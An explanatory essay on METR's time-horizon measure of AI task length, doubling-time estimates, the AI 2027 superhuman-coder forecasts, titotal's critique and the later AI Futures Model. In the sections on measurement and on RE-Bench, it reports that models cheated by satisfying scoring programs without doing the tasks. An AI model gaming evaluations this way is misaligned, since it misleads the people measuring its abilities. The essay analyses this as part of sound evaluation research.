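2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. Where it has no such times, it estimates them.
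3. Each model attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.
6. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

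The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

- *p* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.
- *β* (beta) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). The first is 5.5 times the second, a difference of about 2.5 doublings, which makes *β* about 0.57. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 91% chance of completing an eight-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but a curve fitted to a few hundred tasks is not very reliable at that extreme.

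A 12-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on the kind of task in METR's set that takes a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May 2026 that a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. He is right about unsupervised work, but a model with a 50% success rate may still be very useful to someone who can easily check the result and try again.

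### The series and its doubling times

The first five horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
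|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Near the limit of the test |

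METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and at 3.6 hours in January 2026. The model had not improved, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. By April, Lee's estimate for GPT-5 was about three hours.

METR's estimates of the doubling time for task length differ mainly in which models they include. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months for models since 2019. In its January 2026 update, METR confirmed this with an estimate of 196 days, but found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate but no range for the 89-day estimate, which is based on the fewest models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024.

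Part of the apparent speed came from the change of tasks. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty and is better overall.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 131 days, that would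 shift a forecast by only about five months. An error in the doubling time matters far more because its effect grows with every doubling.

If METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average engineer, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this biased the doubling time.

### From 12 hours to a working year

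Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / present horizon)

From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. Counting from early February 2026 gives these dates for the 50% horizon:

| Doubling time | Models in the fit | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
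| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

A doubling time of exactly four months, which Kokotajlo was using in April 2026, gives May 2027 and July 2028. The starting point is also uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was between 5 and 66 hours, the middle row's date for a working year could fall anywhere from November 2027 to March 2029.

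More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, made a similar extrapolation in a September 2026 paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they concluded that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The trend would not have to accelerate further for the horizon to reach that length. If it doubles every 131 days, it would be about seven working months by then, and even the 196-day trend gives a month and a half. The bolder assumption is that success on METR's tasks would carry over to research projects.

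Forecasters disagree far more about how long a task AI must be able to complete than about the doubling time. METR's first paper extrapolated to tasks of one working month. In April 2026 Kokotajlo required one year for an automated coder, and other forecasters have used many years. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years adds 6.9 doublings, which delays the date by 2.5 years at 131 days per doubling and by 3.7 years at 196. The choice of doubling time changes the date at which AI reaches one-month tasks by only 13 months.

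Forecasters have good reasons to set the required horizon either high or low. Software teams divide large projects into pieces, and few pieces take one person longer than a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon could do almost any of them. But an engineer who has spent three years on a system knows things about it that no self-contained task tests. Real work is also messier than METR's benchmark tasks. A forecaster may therefore require a very long horizon on those tasks as a safety margin, even without believing that coding requires anyone to work alone for years.

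The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at that rate was four hours in early 2026. Reaching one year would take nine more doublings, or three years at four months each, which gives early 2029. A forecaster who keeps that requirement but expects an earlier date must assume that doublings will get faster.

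### Whether the doublings get shorter

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. The 50% horizon then reaches a working year after about 22 months, in late 2027, compared with 30 months at a constant rate. The total time for all future doublings, however many there are, is also limited:

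4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

By June 2029 the horizon would be infinite, meaning that the AI's chance of success would no longer fall as tasks got longer. A competent organisation already comes close to this, since it can usually finish a long project if it can finish each part and notice its own mistakes. An AI that matched people on projects of every length would need an infinite horizon by METR's measure. Steady doubling never produces one, so for AI to match people in this way, the doubling must at some point speed up.

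A second argument is that later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires a model to plan, test its work and recover from errors. The doubling from one-year to two-year tasks may require hardly anything new. AI's contribution to research could shorten doubling times further. *AI 2027* gave weight to a superexponential curve for such reasons.

None of this determines when the bend comes, which could be long after the horizon passes a working year. Long projects may also have difficulties that short tasks lack, such as slow feedback and few training examples. Another explanation for the acceleration since 2024 is that developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. While this training was a small part of the budget, developers could increase it much faster than the budget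 as a whole. They cannot do so once it takes up a large share, and the horizon may then return to slower growth. Greenblatt had thought it possible that this expansion would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than half as long, even on METR's later, higher estimate.

The LessWrong user β-redex called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which showed four hours at the end of 2025. No model had reached four hours by then, but Claude Mythos Preview did a few months later. Ajeya Cotra likewise wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

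So far, the data fit both a curve and a straight line that became steeper in 2024, but the two diverge quickly after 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warned in November that small changes in the rate of acceleration can lead to dramatically different dates. Measurements of longer horizons would show which fit is right, but METR's tasks had already become too easy to provide them.

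### Where the measurement breaks down

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein also stressed how noisy the measurement was. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

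Because there are so few long tasks, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning tasks, both of which OpenAI had said it was targeting with its coding models. Training on such tasks lengthens a model's horizon, even if the developer doesn't intend it to, and the improvement may not extend to other work.

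Another problem is that a model may cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose a model passes six of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks but cheats on three of those six. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluators accept every pass, 30% if they count cheating as failure, and 43% if they discard the three attempts that involved cheating. Only the first method puts the model's 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR revised or removed some tasks in January partly because they were easy to cheat on. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, and in June 2026 it described them as not robust.

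Marcus suggested that requiring higher success rates would leave plenty of room to measure progress with the existing tasks. This works for a while at 80%, since Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at that rate is four hours, well within the range METR can measure. It works less well at 95% or 99%, because a few tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring could lower the measured time horizon of even a perfect model.

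METR responded by building harder tests. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicly available models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

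The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the failure to design useful ones is a real obstacle to using the coding trend to predict when that research will be automated. Forecasters also cannot calculate a doubling time from a success rate of zero. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

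The same difference affects METR's work at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the capability index there covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

### Success on real research tasks

METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes its list of systematic differences: a program can score every task, no other people or AI agents take part, few tasks limit the resources a model may use, and very few penalize mistakes. He goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, since a model that can't do the tidy version of a task is unlikely to manage the messy one. But the horizon may well be closer to an upper limit on the length of real tasks a model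 can complete than to an average.

OpenAI has published the best evidence on messy, real-world tasks. Its report of 18 November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents succeeded on tasks that the company's researchers gave them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Between March and October, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

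The averages combine very different success rates for different types of task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 72% of technical questions, 35% of attempts to launch a training run, 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluation, and 25% of tasks involving code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. No single time horizon describes what these agents can do, because their chance of completing a three-hour task depends on what it involves.

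OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. They may also have delegated harder tasks as the models improved, which would lower it. Delegation did change a lot. In October, the typical researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, about 11 times as long as in May, and would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices.

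The report also covers who came up with the research ideas, which task length does not measure. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. For both models, researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

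In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares such figures with the benchmark trend. METR has not measured the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a five-point gain has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are 33 times the horizon he found for real work at OpenAI (about 16 minutes) and 41 times the one at Google (nine minutes). He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

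If real and benchmark horizons doubled at the same speed, a 33-fold gap would delay the real horizon by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the real horizon grows more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer, so the second part of Naam's argument matters more for forecasts.

Naam notes that *AI 2027* had warned of some gap, and that METR records the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of it. If OpenAI's times are those of researchers who know the code, this difference could account for a factor of up to ten, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. METR's open-ended tasks are meant to measure that remainder. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from coding uplift, and Lifland moved his forecast to 2027 in November partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam's critique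 weakens that forecast less than it weakens one that only extends the horizon trend.

OpenAI's published success rates may explain why the two sides see such different speeds. Fitting METR's curve through the rates for the two groups of tasks, treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a rough 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The fit is very crude because it uses only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside them. The mix of tasks also changed in the meantime. But it is plausible that agents became much more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would help a researcher who checks every result, but a company that wants to stop checking would still need more dependable agents.

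## The superhuman-coder forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn METR's trend into a date. It appeared within weeks of METR's first paper on the trend and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI agents bungle simple errands. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder (SC), and later that year AI takes over the rest of its research and becomes superintelligent. The team trusted the first part of this story more than the rest. Its role-playing exercise for researchers, congressional staff and journalists starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after the SC appears, because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*.

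In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two models of when a leading developer would have a superhuman coder (SC) for internal use. They also asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for their own estimates. All the forecasts assume that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply-chain disruption delays development.

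### Extending the time horizon

The simpler model, "time-horizon extension", starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task on which it succeeded 80% of the time. The model then calculates when AI's horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder (SC). Each simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose. The table gives each input's central value, with its 80% range in brackets. Required horizons are in working time.

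| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon required for an SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
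| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025 and the faster rates since 2023, which rested on little data.

Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks lack many difficulties of real work and because the people METR timed were slower than a company's own experts. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's experts.

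The central values show how much these choices matter. Counting from March 2025, with no help from AI and no allowance for cost or internal models, the horizon reaches the required length on these dates:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | December 2028 | August 2027 |

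Lifland's requirement is about 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only eight if each doubling takes less time than the last.

### From a benchmark to real work

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, "benchmarks and gaps", because it estimates the difficulties of real work separately instead of accounting for them all with a very long required horizon. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one on which a model could succeed by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

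A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches METR's reference solution. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached that level in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% range for the saturation date ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch used a range from September 2025 to January 2031.

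An AI at that level would still need a lot of supervision on a real day-long task, so the forecasters listed what else it would have to learn and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | What the AI must become able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and tests, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
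| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same with no tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Work across several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of a leading developer | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 copies per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
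| Everything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The central estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long tasks soonest, but it gave longer estimates than the other two for every other gap. Its largest estimate was for working without feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about three times, so agents would lose more if nobody supplied a score. FutureSearch also pointed out that real projects involve dozens of people whose wishes conflict and change.

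Lifland based his six-month estimate for the same gap on a chain of guesses. He guessed that losing the intermediate feedback on RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because much real work is far harder to evaluate than that, and then kept only 10–50% of the result, because an AI that could manage huge coding projects would already have learned most of the skill. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. He had no data that would have allowed a much better estimate. But most of the list consists of similar judgements, and FutureSearch's total shows how much another careful forecaster's judgements could differ.

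### Speed-ups before the milestone

In both models, AI starts to speed up research long before the SC arrives. The forecasters first add up the remaining work in months at the 2024 pace, then work through those months faster and faster. In a central case, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the SC arrives (Jurkovic's figure for the SC is 5.5). Half of AI progress in 2024 came from growth in compute, which the models do not let AI accelerate:

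overall pace = (algorithmic pace + 1) / 2

An SC therefore makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the part of the pace above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, a factor of 75. If *x* is the share of the work already done:

algorithmic pace = 1 + 0.1 × 75^*x*

By mistake, their code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier:

algorithmic pace = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^*x*

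Both formulas give a speed-up of 1.1 at the start of the work and 8.5 at the end, but at the halfway point the intended formula gives 1.87 and the one in the code gives 3.06. So work that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace takes 39 months under the intended formula and 31 under the one in the code. The faulty speed-up moves Lifland's 2031 and 2028 dates in the earlier table to roughly mid-2028 and late 2026. The median from his simulations, August 2027, falls between those two dates.

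The benchmarks-and-gaps model also slows the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028. It halves the growth of compute from 2029, because developers may not be able to keep raising their spending so fast. A simulation that has not produced a superhuman coder by then may therefore take many more simulated years to produce one.

### Medians and most likely years

These were the median dates for an SC in April 2025, with 80% ranges:

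| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each forecaster's all-things-considered median was later than the model medians. Lifland added two to three years because the models might be flawed or incomplete, and because other forecasting methods pointed to later dates. None of the three all-things-considered medians fell in 2027, the year the superhuman coder appears in the scenario.

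The most likely years were earlier than the medians. Lifland's forecast using the time-horizon-extension model had a median of August 2027 and a most likely year of 2026. His forecast using the benchmarks-and-gaps model had a median of December 2028 and a most likely year of 2027. Saying that the supplement "predicted 2027" could therefore refer to the median of the first model or the most likely year of the second.

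The group also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means roughly TED-AI. At publication, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 in February 2025, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convincing.

Newspapers confused these numbers when the group released a new model in December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's result for median inputs. They also presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, although the group's website was showing Lifland's inputs. Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later.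 Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. But comparing a most likely year with a later median exaggerates the change, because the two would differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym took the models and their code apart. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Shrinking doublings have a finite total, which for a 10% reduction is ten times the first doubling:

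4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

With shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its length in March 2025. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would delay the SC by more than 13 years, but with shrinking doubling times they would delay Lifland's April 2028 date by eight months.

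A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The median could move because about half the simulations did not use shrinking doubling times.

titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but this curve is already steep before it reaches Lifland's requirement. The doubling from five-year to ten-year tasks takes 27 days, not counting any speed-up from AI. In an example from further along the curve, which titotal gave when the authors replied, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish one thousand-year task, so it is hard to see how developers could produce such an improvement in five weeks.

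The speed-ups were also inconsistent with the forecasters' own beliefs. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI had made AI research about two-thirds faster since 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated 3–30%. Removing the speed-ups delayed Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median by four years. The speed-ups also made horizons grow faster than exponentially, even in the simulations with "exponential" growth.

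The central curves matched METR's past data poorly. METR had measured only 11 models, and these were too few to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to those 11 points: the superexponential curve, without speed-ups, and a slower-growing one with the same number of adjustable parameters. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

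titotal found from the code that the simulations used the forecasters' own date ranges and did not directly use the RE-Bench curve. The forecasters had also publicised a graph of "AI 2027's prediction" that neither model had produced. Its caption gave the improvement per doubling as 15%, but the models used 10%.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That is a fair defence of the inputs for which nobody has data, but not of the speed-up formula, which contradicted an estimate in the same document.

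### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, which better accounted for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out, added 13 months to the time-horizon median. He also let the 10% reduction vary and made shrinking doublings more likely to begin at longer horizons. His medians moved to February 2029 for time-horizon extension and March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps.

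After titotal's critique, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph misrepresented their model and that RE-Bench could plausibly be removed from it. They also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, that developers now release models sooner after training them, because titotal had shown that this makes progress look faster than it is. They rightly rejected a RE-Bench curve fitted without a judgement about the highest possible score, because such a curve levelled off at about 0.5, although the reference solutions score 1.

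Correcting the error in the speed-up formula moved the median about nine months later. In a longer reply later in 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project estimated that all the corrections to time-horizon extension together moved the forecast more than two years later. Lifland's median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. In December, Lifland added that he had also reasoned wrongly about cost and speed. The correct calculation would have given 0.7 years from RE-Bench data or 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data, compared with the 6.9 months in his forecast.

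Correcting the formula made the model's estimates of past speed-ups look much better. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's past data more closely, while the exponential curve fitted it less closely. The authors admitted that this was luck, because they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it.

They kept superexponential growth, and by late 2025 they thought their original 45% had been too low, partly because an AI that outperforms people at every task length would need an infinite horizon. In their more cautious April supplement, they had noted that METR counts an AI's own success rate, which could keep falling on longer tasks even if the AI always did better than people. The infinite-horizon argument also gives no reason for doubling times to start shrinking immediately, as they did in 45% of Lifland's April simulations. His May revision, which often delays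 the change, fits the argument better. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in June that someone who rejected superexponential growth entirely, but accepted the rest of the revised model, would still put the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 above 10%.

The remaining dispute was about whether anyone should act on such a model. According to titotal, people should base decisions on a model only if it has strong theoretical support or fits the data well. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that it thinks an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone choosing whether to start law school, for example, is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. This argument justifies building the model, but corrections that move its median by 27 months are a good reason not to rely on the exact year.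 A 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still high enough to plan for.

The group replaced both models in December 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

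## The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, simulates a leading AI company year by year. The models behind *AI 2027* assumed values for the speed-up from AI at the start and end, and used a formula to fill in the rest. The new model calculates the speed-up based on the company's coders, its chips and the share of coding that AI can do. Its first stage ends with the automated coder (AC), and later stages cover the rest of AI research.

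### How the simulation works

The simulation repeats the same loop over and over:

1. The company has a number of human coders and a stock of chips, and the forecasters project how both will grow. Fixed shares of the chips go to training, to experiments and to running AI coders.
2. AI does the coding tasks it can do, and the human coders spread their time over the rest. Together they supply the coding labor.
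3. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company gets through.
4. The experiments lead to better methods, at a rate that also depends on research taste. As in *GATE*, each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
5. Better methods, multiplied by training compute, give effective compute.
6. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the coding tasks, which adds to the labor in step 2.

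The feedback is limited while people still do some of the coding tasks. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks instantly and for free, people can spend all their time on the rest, and with the default settings coding labor rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)^1.5. That limit is 2.8 when AI does half the tasks and 32 when it does 90%. With Davidson's exponent of 3, it would be 8 and 1,000.

The model then takes roughly the square root of this labor, because multiplying the number of coders working in parallel helps less than multiplying their speed by the same factor. A 2.8-fold increase in labor therefore has the same effect as making every coder 1.7 times as fast, and a 32-fold increase has the same effect as making them 5.6 times as fast.

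Experiments also need chips, which coding agents do not supply. The forecasters were very unsure how much this matters. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research ran from 2 times to about 200 times.

### Measurements and guesses

The loop alone does not determine how much effective compute an AC needs, so in December 2025 the group derived that amount from METR's time horizons. METR plots horizons against release dates, but the group related them to effective compute, with each doubling of the horizon requiring a certain amount. Each forecaster then chose the horizon an AC would need and extended the relationship to that point. Unlike a straight line on METR's chart, the model shows the horizon growing more slowly if the supply of chips does.

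The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". METR's horizons are measurements, and the past growth of computing power is reasonably well documented, but the required horizon is one of the guesses. In the original model, Kokotajlo thought an AC would need a horizon of three years, while Lifland estimated 130 years, a difference of more than five doublings.

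The model also requires a guess about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Kokotajlo assumed that it does, and his settings gave an AC in 2029. When he switched to a steady exponential trend and kept his other settings, the date moved to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons were doubling every four months, as they recently had been, the steady trend gave 2030. He doubted that he should have kept the other settings, because the choice of trend affects what a given horizon means and therefore which horizon an AC needs.

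Like the *AI 2027* models, the program runs the simulation many times with varied inputs. If 30% of the runs reach an AC by the end of 2028, the model's probability of an AC by then is 30%. In Lifland's runs, the median date was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the late dates are spread out partly because the model projects slower growth in compute and staff further into the future. A run that doesn't reach an AC by the early 2030s can therefore take decades longer.

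The group has little confidence in those late dates. It uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data began with a model from 2019, so in December 2025 the rule supported extrapolating to about 2032.

### Why the date moved by five years

To compare the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, the group ran each of them once, with every input at Lifland's median. The old time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the difference of about five years as follows:

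| Change | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less acceleration from AI before the SC arrives | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth of the company's compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year later |

The two years in the second row have two causes, one of which is diminishing returns. The old model assumed, through an oversight, that an AI that doubled the pace of software research would double it permanently. In the new model, the company uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the growth rate jumps and then falls back unless research effort keeps rising.

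The other cause is that AI systems partway to an SC speed up AI research less in the new model than in the old one. Half of this change comes from correcting the error in the old speed-up formula. The other half comes from replacing the old method of filling in intermediate values, which gave larger speed-ups than the new model even without the error.

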